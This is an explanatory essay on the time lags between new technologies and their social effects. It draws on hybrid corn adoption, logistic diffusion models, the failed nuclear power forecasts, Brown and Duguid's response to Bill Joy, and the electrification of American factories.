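# Time lags in establishing complex socio-technical systems, and what they imply for forecasting social change

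## What a time lag is and how it is measured

A time lag is the interval between a new technology's appearance and its effect on how people live and work. For large technologies it has often lasted decades, because engineers first have to turn the invention into something usable, and then buyers, builders, employers and lawmakers have to fit it in with the machines, skills and rules they already have. Economists, historians and sociologists have measured such lags since the 1930s and still disagree about what they imply. Some argue that a long delay is inherent in any large technology, some that the delay ends in a late surge of effects, and some that lags are getting shorter. Anyone who forecasts social change makes an assumption about these lags, even if they don't state it.

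Delays tend to be longest where a technology works only as part of a socio-technical system, which consists of equipment and the people, organisations, rules and skills that make it run. For example, a car needs roads, fuel stations and repair shops to be useful for ordinary travel, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo point out in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* It also needs people who can drive, an authority to license them and companies to insure them. Cars also depended on high-quality steel sheet, new methods of refining oil, pipelines, and the mass production that made them affordable to ordinary households, as Grübler describes in *Time for a Change*. Different industries and governments built these parts, and a delay in any of them could hold back the whole system.

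### Choosing the dates

Scholars usually follow the economist Joseph Schumpeter in dividing the history of a technology into three stages. Invention is the first working method, innovation the first usable product, and diffusion the spread of that product among users. Grübler illustrates these stages with nuclear power. Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago showed in 1942 that a controlled chain reaction was possible. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial electricity in 1958, and some forty years later more than a hundred reactors supplied about 20% of American power. The sixteen years between Fermi's reactor and Shippingport were not unusual, since an analysis of several hundred major innovations found that the gap between invention and innovation was typically fifteen to forty years.

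A product's measurable social effect needs to be dated separately from its spread, because the effect can come much later. Cars had replaced horses on American roads by the 1930s, within about three decades. Commuting by car then created suburbs, which created more demand for cars. Dating the car's effect to the disappearance of horses would miss much of how cars changed American life.

"How long did it take?" therefore has a different answer for each pair of dates. Hybrid corn, the crop on which economists first learned to measure diffusion, makes the point well because its history is so well documented. Farmers had always planted seed from corn that pollinated freely in the field. Hybrid seed comes from crossing specially inbred lines, and it yields roughly 15 to 20% more. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, gives the dates from which these intervals follow:

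| Event that starts the clock | Years until hybrids covered 90% of Iowa's corn acreage, in 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1908: George Shull proposes crossing inbred lines | 32 |
| 1918: Donald Jones proposes the double cross, which makes seed production practical | 22 |
| 1924: first sale of hybrid seed in Iowa | 16 |
| 1933: experiment stations begin distributing hybrids in commercial quantities | 7 |
| 1935: hybrids cover 6% of Iowa's corn acreage | 5 |

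Every row is correct, so a writer can make the change look slow by choosing the top row or fast by choosing the bottom one.

Using different starting points for different technologies causes a larger error. In the late 1990s politicians, consultants and journalists repeated that radio had needed 38 years to reach 50 million users and television 13, while the internet had needed only four. *The Internet as Hyperbole* (Hannemyr, 2003) traced the figures to a 1997 report by the bank Morgan Stanley and a 1998 report by the US Department of Commerce. The department had counted the internet's years from 1993, when a popular web browser appeared, although the network was then decades old and had millions of users. Hannemyr counted from the year when each technology took its lasting public form: 1920 for radio, with the first commercial station, 1945 for television, and 1989 for the internet, with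 the first commercial providers. By this count, all three reached 50 million Americans in under ten years. Only the telephone was slow, taking about 43 years from the New Haven exchange of 1878. The recount is rough, because it treats everyone in a connected household as a user and because some 400,000 Americans were already on the internet at the start of 1989. But both flaws make the internet's spread look faster than it was, so correcting them would not support the original claim.

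### The S-curve and takeover time

A count of years between two dates discards everything that happened in between. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the remaining non-users run out. The standard description of this S-curve is the logistic function:

share(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here K is the ceiling, the share of potential users (or acres, or households) that adoption eventually reaches. The midpoint t0 is the year when adoption is at half the ceiling and growing fastest. The rate r sets the steepness of the curve. At any moment the share grows by r × share × (1 − share/K) per year, so growth depends on how many have adopted and how far the share is below the ceiling.

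The rate r is hard to picture, and most researchers convert it into a takeover time, the years an S-curve needs to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Write f for the share divided by K. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(f / (1 − f)) = r(t − t0)

At f = 0.1 the left side equals −ln 9, and at f = 0.9 it equals +ln 9. The difference is 2 ln 9, or ln 81 (about 4.39), so the takeover time is ln(81)/r.

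The same equation gives the timing of the early part of the curve, which matters more to a forecaster. At 1% of the ceiling the left side is −ln 99, and at 50% it is zero, so the climb from 1% to 50% lasts ln(99)/r, or about 1.05 takeover times. That is 10.5 years for a takeover time of 10 years, and about 42 years for one of 40. More than half of that time passes before adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling. A technology with a 40-year takeover time takes about 22 years to go from 1% to 10%, which is long enough for many people to conclude that it has failed.

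Far below the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as K × exp(r(t − t0)), which is exponential growth. Fitting early data can therefore determine r, but it cannot distinguish a high ceiling with a late midpoint from a low ceiling with an early one.

Takeover times vary widely. For the United States, Grübler reports 31 years for the canal network, 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads, but only 12 for cars replacing horses. Catalytic converters also took 12 years to spread through the car fleet. Grübler explains that horses and cars both have working lives of about ten to twelve years, so owners switched when they were due for a replacement. In two American samples, the larger with 265 cases of technical, economic and social change, the average was between 40 and 60 years. The most common values were between 15 and 30 years, because a few processes lasting a century or more pull the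 average up. All these figures are probably skewed towards slow changes, since few researchers document fashions that last only a season.

### The founding case

Griliches studied why some American states adopted hybrid corn years before others. The data were the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed each year in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Explaining each year's figure separately did not work, so Griliches fitted a logistic curve to each area's data and compared three numbers: the origin (the year the area passed 10% of its ceiling), the slope (r in the formula above) and the ceiling.

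Iowa had an origin around 1936, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100%, while Alabama had an origin around 1948, a slope of 0.51 and a ceiling of 80%. These slopes give takeover times of 4.3 years for Iowa and 8.6 years for Alabama.

For most of the twelve-year delay, nobody could sell Alabama's farmers suitable seed, so the delay does not mean they were more stubborn. Hybrids bred for Iowa's growing season do badly in the Deep South, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and the southern experiment stations produced little of importance until the middle 1940s. Private seed companies went first to the places with the most corn to plant. Griliches therefore separated a lag in availability, caused by suppliers, from a lag in acceptance, caused by users. The distinction applies well beyond corn, since a low adoption figure does not show which kind of lag is responsible.

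Farmers accepted hybrid corn faster where it was more profitable. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by a similar percentage everywhere, so farmers gained more bushels per acre on rich land, and more in total if they planted many acres. Past yields and corn acreage per farm accounted for about two-thirds of the differences in slope between states.

The curves fit the data almost perfectly, but this is weaker evidence for the exact logistic shape than it looks. Griliches chose the ceilings by eye and dropped observations below 5% and above 95% of them. The government statisticians who compiled the figures were also told to adjust doubtful data with a growth curve. Griliches read their correspondence and judged the effect small, since the published series still fluctuated from year to year. The main finding still holds, because Iowa's move from 6% to 90% in five years does not depend on any fitted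 curve.

### Why adopters follow an S-curve

Griliches used the logistic as a convenient summary and offered no real theory of it, as David (2003) notes in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. The economist Edwin Mansfield supplied one in 1961. Suppose people learn of an innovation only from those who already use it, and that they meet at random. If P is the share who have adopted, the chance that a meeting brings a user together with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). Adoption then grows as

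dP/dt = n × P(1 − P)

where n measures how readily a newly informed person adopts. The solution is the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% and r equal to n. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to spread the word, and slow at the end because there are few people left to tell. Economists call this the epidemic model.

David preferred an explanation in which everyone is fully informed from the start. Users differ in how much they would gain, and each adopts when the gain exceeds the cost. If gains follow a bell-shaped distribution and the cost falls steadily, the few users with the most to gain adopt early, the large middle group follows within a short span, and those with the least to gain adopt last. The cumulative number of adopters again follows an S-curve. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* treats this explanation, called the probit model, as the leading alternative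 to the epidemic model.

Farm tractors are a good example of unequal gains. They went on sale in the United States around 1910, but farmers bought few before 1920 and kept adding them until about 1960. This slow adoption long puzzled economists. Farmers can hardly have taken that long to hear about tractors. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, summarises work by Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri that explains the pace by comparing the full cost of tractor power and horse power, including labour. Tractor prices fell most steeply before 1920, with little effect on adoption. Farm wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s and then rose until the end of the Second World War, and that rise made a labour-saving machine worth buying.

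People who expect to gain from a technology can also have good reason to wait. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, observes that the choice is between adopting now and adopting later. Much of the expense and effort, especially the effort of learning, comes at the start, and adopters cannot recover it if the technology proves less useful than they expected. The more uncertain the benefit, the stronger the reason to let others adopt first.

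Both models produce an S-curve, so the curve's shape cannot show which is right, but the answer matters to anyone hoping to shorten a lag. Publicity works where people lack information, but if they know about the technology and do not yet gain enough from it, only a change in costs or benefits will help. In practice, both information and profitability affect adoption. Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, and found that the time until half the large firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years, with an average of 7.8. Firms adopted faster when the investment paid back sooner and cost less relative to their size, even though Mansfield's theory was about the spread of information. Both factors may also have affected the spread of hybrid corn. Sutch, in *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, suggests that the drought showed farmers that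 hybrids tolerated dry conditions. Some then adopted seed that would not have been profitable in a normal year, and their purchases helped lead the rest to adopt. If so, profit in ordinary seasons explains less of the early spread than Griliches believed.

### Counting users and measuring use

Most adoption figures measure what economists call the extensive margin, which is how many people or firms use a technology at all. The intensive margin is how much each of them uses it. If 80% of firms use a machine and each uses it for 5% of their work, the machine does about 4% of all the work, assuming the firms are of equal size. The 80% figure is accurate but a poor guide to any effect on output or jobs.

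Even in the corn fields, the percentage of farmers who had tried hybrids ran well ahead of the percentage of acreage planted with them, and acreage determined the harvest. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) showed that almost no Iowa farmer planted a whole corn crop with hybrids at the first attempt. Farmers tried them on a small part of their land and expanded once they had seen the result. First-time users became bolder only very late in the process.

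In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006) assembled data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries, and found that technologies do not spread along a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity of use. This is partly because a share of households cannot exceed 100%, while electricity consumption per person has no such limit and can keep rising for decades after the last house is connected, as people find new uses for it. A takeover time calculated from user counts measures how quickly people start using a technology. The effects a forecaster usually cares about depend on how much people use it, which can still be small when the number of users has almost stopped growing.

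## The case for slow change: dependence on existing networks

People can own a technology for years and still use it little because the things it depends on are missing or have not yet changed. Scholars who expect large technologies to change society slowly start from this dependence. In its strongest form, their argument applies even when users are willing and engineers work quickly, because a new technology has to work within networks of equipment, organisations, rules and skills that its inventors do not control. Nobody can therefore work out the pace of change by studying the technology alone.

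One of the best-known versions of the argument was a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". He most feared machines and organisms that could copy themselves, and wanted researchers to refuse to work on the most dangerous technologies. John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, replied the same month. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid 2000) argued that Joy saw the technology clearly but missed the controls on it. It described technology and social institutions, including governments, courts, markets, professional networks and social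 movements, as shaping each other, so that each "drives, restrains and accelerates change in the other".

Brown and Duguid used the term "tunnel vision" for forecasters' usual mistake of extrapolating a technology's progress while leaving out the people who will have to build, buy, regulate or oppose it. Forecasters who do this count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

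Suppose a technology needs ten separate changes before it affects daily life, and each has a 90% chance of happening within ten years. If the changes are independent, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty changes it is about 12%. Real changes are seldom independent, and this raises the odds. More cars make it worth opening fuel stations, for example, and more fuel stations make it worth buying a car. But a forecaster who considers only the first change will still put the chance at 90%, which is too high.

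### Forecasts that left society out

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, expanded the argument and illustrated it with failed forecasts. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told readers of *Collier's* magazine that uranium-235 would heat, light and power their homes within their lifetimes. A reactor the size of a typewriter would drive the family car, although most families would prefer to travel by nuclear rocket. The fuel would be so cheap that charging for it would make little sense, according to a summary by JF Ptak Science Books (2015). Langer admitted that nobody had yet worked any of this out, but called the remaining problems "difficulties of detail".

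Langer wrote this two years before Fermi's reactor ran in Chicago, so he based the forecast on laboratory physics rather than a working reactor. Engineering obstacles may have contributed as much as social ones to its failure. J. Robert Oppenheimer, a colleague of Langer's who later led the wartime bomb laboratory, wrote in 1945 that he did not expect nuclear units to power cars or aeroplanes.

Commercial nuclear power is a better test, because by the 1970s it already worked. Brown and Duguid report that as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, and that there were about 100 in 2001. The figure of 4,000 probably refers to the whole world. Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000* reproduces the official American forecasts of December 1974, which put nuclear capacity in 2000 at 850 to 1,400 gigawatts for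 the United States and 2,450 to 3,950 for the world. A large new reactor produced about one gigawatt, so only the top of the world range comes to about 4,000 reactors.

Even after the correction, the forecast was far too high. Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* puts American capacity in 1994 at 99 gigawatts, which makes the forecast too high by a factor of roughly 9 to 14. Brown and Duguid's figures imply a factor of 40. Utilities had never ordered close to the forecast capacity. In March 1974 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1974) counted 44 reactors with operating licences, 54 under construction and 109 on order, with a combined capacity of 198 gigawatts. Even the low forecast was more than four times that total, and utilities later cancelled many of their orders.

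Brown and Duguid blame the shortfall in nuclear power on outside forces, including the environmental movement, regulators, anti-proliferation treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Gielecki and Hewlett, economists at the US Energy Information Administration, give a longer list in which economics matters at least as much. Demand for electricity grew more slowly from the mid-1970s, so utilities needed fewer large plants. Operating costs rose, and corrosion and cracking damaged reactors more than engineers had expected. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, new safety rules required many reactors to shut down for modification. But the accident cannot have started the decline, because utilities had placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978 and never completed any of the reactors they ordered from 1974 onwards.

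Goodman and Krymm listed licensing, finance and public attitudes among the constraints on nuclear power, but they had no way of knowing how much these would slow it down. They noted that nobody could yet quantify several of them. They still expected about 3,600 gigawatts worldwide in 2000. Their estimate for a world where cost was the only consideration was 5,300, so in effect they assumed the constraints would remove about a third. They also allowed for slower growth. World capacity had grown by about 29% a year between 1965 and 1975, and their forecast required only about 16%.

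Brown and Duguid's other main case is the "electronic cottage", a home from which people would run their own businesses once computers freed them from the office. Futurists had long predicted it, and many expected the internet to bring it about quickly by making communication and trade cheaper. Instead, the number of Americans who were self-employed outside farming fell between 1994 and 1999, the first fall over a five-year span since 1960. According to Hipple and Hammond, economists at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the self-employed as a whole fell from 12.1% of workers in 1994 to 10.8% in 1999 and 10.1% in 2015.

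These numbers refute the prediction, but we can infer little from them about the internet's own effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010) dates the decline in the share of unincorporated self-employed workers to 1967 and attributes it mainly to the shrinking of agriculture. Without the internet, self-employment might have fallen further. Part of the electronic cottage did eventually arrive. In 2025, 35.4 million Americans worked at home for pay at least part of the week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People who teleworked or worked at home for pay*. That is more than twice the 15 million who were self-employed in 2015, so most of them must have been employees. Employers adopted the technology that futurists had expected to break them up, the kind of outcome Brown and Duguid thought technological forecasters were bound to miss.

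### Ogburn, Hughes and Kling

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn named the delay between a change in technology and society's adjustment to it "cultural lag". He separated material culture, such as tools and buildings, from the laws, customs and institutions that people adapt to it. Material culture usually changes first, and the rest fits it poorly until it catches up. Ogburn's main example was the factory accident. In the decades after the American Civil War, machinery made work far more dangerous, but the law of negligence allowed injured workers to sue only the person responsible, as Howard Community College's *Sources of Social Change* explains. The lag lasted until lawmakers introduced workers' compensation. Ogburn also thought that lags might pile up as inventions came faster, until people changed many institutions at once.

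*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* records that sociologists used the concept of cultural lag widely until the 1950s, although critics found it subjective. To measure a lag, someone has to decide when the law should have changed and what counts as catching up, and a factory owner and an injured worker would have chosen different dates. Brown and Duguid also disagree with Ogburn about causes. They prefer the term "co-evolution", in which institutions also influence which machines engineers develop. If machines instead advanced by their own logic and society merely followed, an expert on the machines could foresee where society would go.

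The historian Thomas Hughes worked out in detail how this happens. His 1983 history of electric power, *Networks of Power*, assumed that historians could study every large technology as a system, according to Understanding Society's *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). A growing system acquires what Hughes called momentum as it takes in more of its surroundings. Simon Fraser University's *Momentum* gives the example of large companies that buy up their suppliers and try to control their workers' unions. As more people come to have money, careers or habits at stake in the system, it becomes hard to stop or redirect. Momentum holds back outside rivals but helps any invention that extends the system. It can also run out. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, adds later phases to Hughes's account in which mature systems change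 shape, meet opposition or shrink.

Hughes borrowed the term "reverse salient" from military history, where it means a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. In a technology, it is the lagging component that holds back the rest. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, illustrates it with the ship's compass. From the mid-nineteenth century, shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron and installed electric motors and lights, all of which disturbed the magnetic compass. The errors became serious as naval guns gained range, because a small error in direction caused a larger miss at a greater distance. The compass held warships back for years, but once the problem was obvious, it attracted talented inventors, and navies in an arms race helped pay for the work. By the eve of the First World War, Elmer Sperry and others had produced the gyrocompass,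 which uses the earth's rotation and is unaffected by magnetism.

Rob Kling, who studied computers in organisations, applied similar ideas to information technology. *Embracing Technology and the Challenges of Complexity* (Robbin, 2011) summarises his account of "socio-technical interaction networks". In this account, existing relationships between people influence who can use a computer system and for what, and the system then alters those relationships, so its effects cannot be predicted from its technical features alone. This is a good reason to distrust a forecast of rapid change based on those features, but it gives no reason to expect slow change, because a theory that fits every outcome cannot be used to estimate a rate of change. Robbin accepts the core ideas but complains that each new case study of "mutual shaping" adds little to what scholars already know.

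### How an installed base slows a newcomer

The installed base is the equipment, standards and habits already in place. It slows a newcomer partly through simple cost. Suppose a new machine costs $60 a year to own and $40 a year to run, while the old design costs $50 to own and $70 to run. A buyer with no machine compares $100 with $120 and chooses the new one. Someone who already has the old machine, and cannot resell it, has spent the purchase money whatever happens next. That owner compares $70 for keeping it with $100 for replacing it, and keeps it. In general, the owner replaces a working machine early only if

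k + c < m

where k is the yearly cost of owning the new machine, c is its running cost and m is the running cost of the old one.

Most owners wait until a machine wears out before replacing it. If machines last L years and their ages are evenly distributed, 1/L of them wear out each year. Even if every replacement is of the new kind, the new kind takes 0.8 × L years to grow from 10% to 90% of the machines in use. That is about 10 years for equipment that lasts 12 years, and 32 years for equipment that lasts 40. The shorter figure is close to the 12 years that Grübler found for cars replacing horses. The change is faster in a growing market, because first-time buyers have no old machine to replace.

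No network owner can replace a shared standard alone. Computers on the internet exchange data using a common set of rules, the internet protocol. In the 2000s, Lupač observed in *The Hypothesis of the End of the Internet Revolution* that engineers had been discussing a replacement for version 4 of the protocol for more than ten years. A network operator who switches early must still communicate with everyone who has not switched, and so pays for the change immediately but gets most of the benefit later.

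People with a stake in the old system may also refuse to help the new one. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested money and skill, so he often had to set up a new company to make an invention. Private companies long refused to finance ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, because it was incompatible with the telephone system and had no obvious commercial use. A US government agency protected it for about twenty years. Hughes calls such innovations "radical" because they do not fit existing systems. A "conservative" innovation improves a system already in use, and it can still have enormous social effects.

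### Testing the argument

The case for slow change can now be set out as five premises and a conclusion:

1. A large technology affects society only as part of a working socio-technical system.
2. Much of that system already exists when the technology arrives, and other people own and run it.
3. The technology cannot have its main effects until important parts of the existing system change.
4. Those parts change slowly, however fast the technology improves.
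5. The whole system has to wait for its slowest necessary part.

Therefore, a large technology changes society slowly, however fast engineers improve it.

Large technologies need a surrounding system, and other people control most of it. A nuclear reactor needs a grid, a utility to run it, a licence, insurance and somewhere to put its waste. This dependence shows only that the technology alone does not determine the pace of change, which could still be fast, or fast in one country and slow in another.

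The conclusion that change will be slow depends on the third premise, that the existing networks must themselves change. How much they must change varies greatly from case to case. Langer's household reactor would have replaced the power station, the grid, the boiler and the filling station. A commercial reactor feeds the same grid as a coal plant, and the number of power reactors in the world rose from 66 in 1965 to about 200 in 1975. The successful American design also benefited from an earlier network, because the government had already developed the design for submarines.

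Something new can spread very quickly when it can use an existing network. Brown and Duguid themselves mention the World Wide Web, whose explosive growth after the release of the Mosaic browser few people had predicted. The web ran on computers and connections that people already had. They also describe the "I love you" computer virus, which spread from a student's computer in Manila and disabled machines around the world. It required no new equipment, laws or skills, since email was already widely used and people were curious enough to open an affectionate message from a distant acquaintance.

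Lupač mistakenly concluded that the internet revolution was over because the internet had become too entrenched for deep change. Lupač expected any further radical change to come from social movements that merely used the network. Smartphones then gave most people internet access wherever they went, and changed how they shopped, travelled and met one another. The basic protocols did stay much the same, but their stability helped developers, who could build new services without waiting for anyone to rebuild the network.

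The evidence that institutions change slowly is mixed. The US Congress acted in time when it allowed private ownership of nuclear materials and reactors in 1954 and limited the industry's liability for accidents in 1957, the year the Shippingport plant reached full power. But the government postponed the opening of a permanent nuclear waste store from 1998 to 2003, and then to 2010.

Opponents of genetically modified crops acted faster still. Brown and Duguid wrote in April 2000 that the technology had seemed unstoppable barely a year earlier. Since then, protests and boycotts had put its makers on the defensive, and Monsanto had suspended research on sterile seeds. Aventis earned less than $1 million from licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and then faced hundreds of millions in costs when the corn turned up in other crops.

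Here people organised quickly to slow a technology down. This kind of delay requires a deliberate effort, unlike the delay that occurs while old machines wear out. Most of Brown and Duguid's 2001 essay is about deliberate delay. They hoped that warnings such as Joy's would lead people to create new institutions and so prevent the disasters Joy described. A forecaster can use the age of existing equipment to estimate how long it will delay change, but has to guess whether people will organise.

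The slowest part of a system holds up the rest only when people cannot find a way round it. American utilities had no permanent store for their spent nuclear fuel, so they kept it in pools and dry casks at the power stations. At the end of 1992 more than 60 plants held nearly 26,000 tonnes of it and were still generating electricity. The lack of a permanent store did more to discourage new reactors than to shut down existing ones.

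The argument for slow change therefore works best when a technology's main effects require many separate owners to replace long-lived equipment, retrain people or rewrite rules, and when no workaround gives most of the benefit. The conversion of factories to electric power is the standard example, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor now make a related case about AI.

Brown and Duguid chose forecasts that had failed, so their examples cannot show that forecasters generally expect change too soon. Several of the predicted futures never arrived, so they are not examples of long delays. Brown and Duguid also describe a forecaster who made the opposite error, Thomas Malthus, who underestimated how much farming would change. By their reckoning, his assumptions implied that by 2000 population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. Population grew about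 sixfold, and food production kept up because farming improved far more than he had allowed for. Only studies that score whole sets of forecasts, including the successful ones, can show how often forecasters expect change too soon.

### What Brown and Duguid got wrong about machines

Brown and Duguid also made a technical forecast that has failed. They wrote in 2000 that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language or common sense of a five-year-old. They expected software agents to remain good at sorting data and poor at judgement, and therefore to complement people rather than compete with them. Computers now converse on almost any subject, write working software and learn from examples. Brown and Duguid had criticised others for extending a trend in a straight line, but their own forecast extended decades of disappointing progress in language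 and learning in the same way.

None of the five premises depends on how capable a machine is, so this error does not refute the social argument. A machine that converses fluently may still need a buyer, a legal status and a place in an organisation's procedures. But the error was partly about how machines depend on society. Brown and Duguid reasoned that people learn to speak and think by living among other people, so robots without a social life would remain badly handicapped. Language models instead learned from the vast amount of text that people had already written. They did depend on society, as Brown and Duguid insisted, but society did not have to change before they could learn from it.

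Better machines could also weaken the premise that existing systems change slowly. Brown and Duguid assumed that people would do all the work of adapting to a new technology. If machines can rewrite old software, draft new procedures and help train staff, some of that work will take less time. Machines help less where the delay comes from disagreement. Brown and Duguid doubted that robots would threaten society until they could, among other things, enter a debate and pass a law. Machines can now take part in a debate, but passing a law still requires legislators to agree, which may take just as long even if a machine drafts the bill.

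## The case for a late surge: electricity and computers

Many economists treat delay as a period of investment, whereas the case for slow change treats it mainly as an obstacle. In their view, firms first pay for complementary changes, such as the new skills, buildings, procedures and products that a technology needs to be of much use, and get the return years later. A technology can therefore have small effects for decades and large ones afterwards, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the early years will underestimate the later effects.

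The economist Paul David popularized this argument in 1990 by comparing the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. American factories took almost forty years to get half their power from electric motors, and their productivity then grew faster than ever. Whether the comparison holds depends on what happened inside the factories, where most owners who bought electric motors early kept working much as they had before.

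### Four ways to power a factory

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned iron or steel shafts about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread. All the shafting turned from morning to night, however few machines were running, and used between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

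Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one or two large motors. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam some distance upriver, but the shafts, belts and looms stayed where they were.

In the 1890s some firms adopted group drive, dividing their machines into groups and giving each group its own motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor. Managers could shut down one department while the others kept running, and could put related machines in one workshop. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even a 25% saving lowered total costs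 by less than 1%.

The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive because the motors needed five to seven times as much capacity in total. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load, whereas a group's motor only had to supply the average load, since the machines rarely all worked at full power together.

Owners paid for this extra capacity because they could now arrange the factory around the work. Machines could stand in the order that materials passed through them, so workers spent less time carrying things. With no shafting overhead, cranes could reach any part of the floor, and there was room for better lighting. Roofs no longer had to hold up heavy shafts, so factories could be lighter and single-storey. A broken motor stopped one machine instead of a roomful. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia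 University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

### Why owners waited

In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric lamps lit only about 3% of American homes, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's 1990 article. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving factory machinery. Their share reached 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% fits these figures fairly well and gives a takeover time of about 30 years.

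For many owners, waiting to electrify made financial sense because they had already paid for their existing equipment. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay before the 1920s to the large number of steam- and water-powered plants that still worked well. Group drive was popular partly because owners could add motors to the equipment they had. Utilities won customers much more easily among firms that were building new factories.

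Electric power was also expensive at first, and in many places nobody sold it. In 1909 manufacturers still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity. Utilities then built large stations with steam turbines and used alternating current to send power over long distances, and by 1919 they supplied 57% of that capacity. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and about 10% a year from 1912 to 1920.

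Even a factory with cheap power needed suitable machines and people who could plan the conversion. Toolmakers had always designed their machines to run from a belt. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted about 30% of their range for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Few manufacturers had engineers with experience of electric drive, and the gains depended on applying it well. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend its customers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

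In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) tested some of these explanations on individual factories, using reports that North Carolina manufacturers made to the state between 1905 and 1926. Mills with water power were slower to electrify than mills with steam engines, which Damron attributes to the money already invested in water power. Corporations electrified more readily than partnerships and sole owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Being near a hydroelectric plant also made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres.

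These causes of delay did not all have the same remedy. Cheaper electricity helped everyone within reach of a power line, but it did little for a partnership that could not borrow or a mill whose water wheel had years of use left.

### The surge of the 1920s

Productivity changed direction in the decade after electric motors passed the halfway mark. Devine reproduces the standard estimates for American manufacturing, converted here so that 1899 equals 100:

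| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 100 | 100 |
| 1909 | 25% | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53% | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78% | 220 | 107 |

Manufacturers had got less output from each unit of capital for twenty years, then suddenly got much more in the 1920s. This fits David's argument, because firms using group drive often bought motors on top of their old equipment, while unit drive let them do without shafting and pass more material through the same machines.

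Economists combine the two kinds of productivity into total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital together. David and Wright report that it grew in manufacturing by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something most factories shared.

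Part of this timing follows from arithmetic. Suppose a new method needs a fraction g less input per unit of output, and a share f of production already uses it. Average input per unit is then 1 − gf, and productivity grows at the rate

g × (df/dt) / (1 − gf)

On a logistic curve, adoption rises fastest when it reaches 50%. Productivity growth peaks slightly later, because average inputs per unit of output keep falling and each further saving is a larger share of what remains. If the new method saves a fifth of inputs, which means 25% more output from the same inputs, the peak comes at 53% adoption. With a takeover time of 30 years, the method then adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At 5% adoption it adds little more than 0.1 points, which an economist could easily miss.

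But the same arithmetic produces a gradual rise and fall in productivity growth, while growth in American manufacturing productivity jumped by more than four percentage points. Either unit drive brought larger gains than the earlier motors or something else also raised productivity, and probably both. Manufacturing productivity rose by 76% over the decade, or 5.8% a year. If every factory had gained 25% from unit drive over the decade, unit drive would account for only about 2.3% a year. Damron cites studies, including David's, that attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth to electrification.

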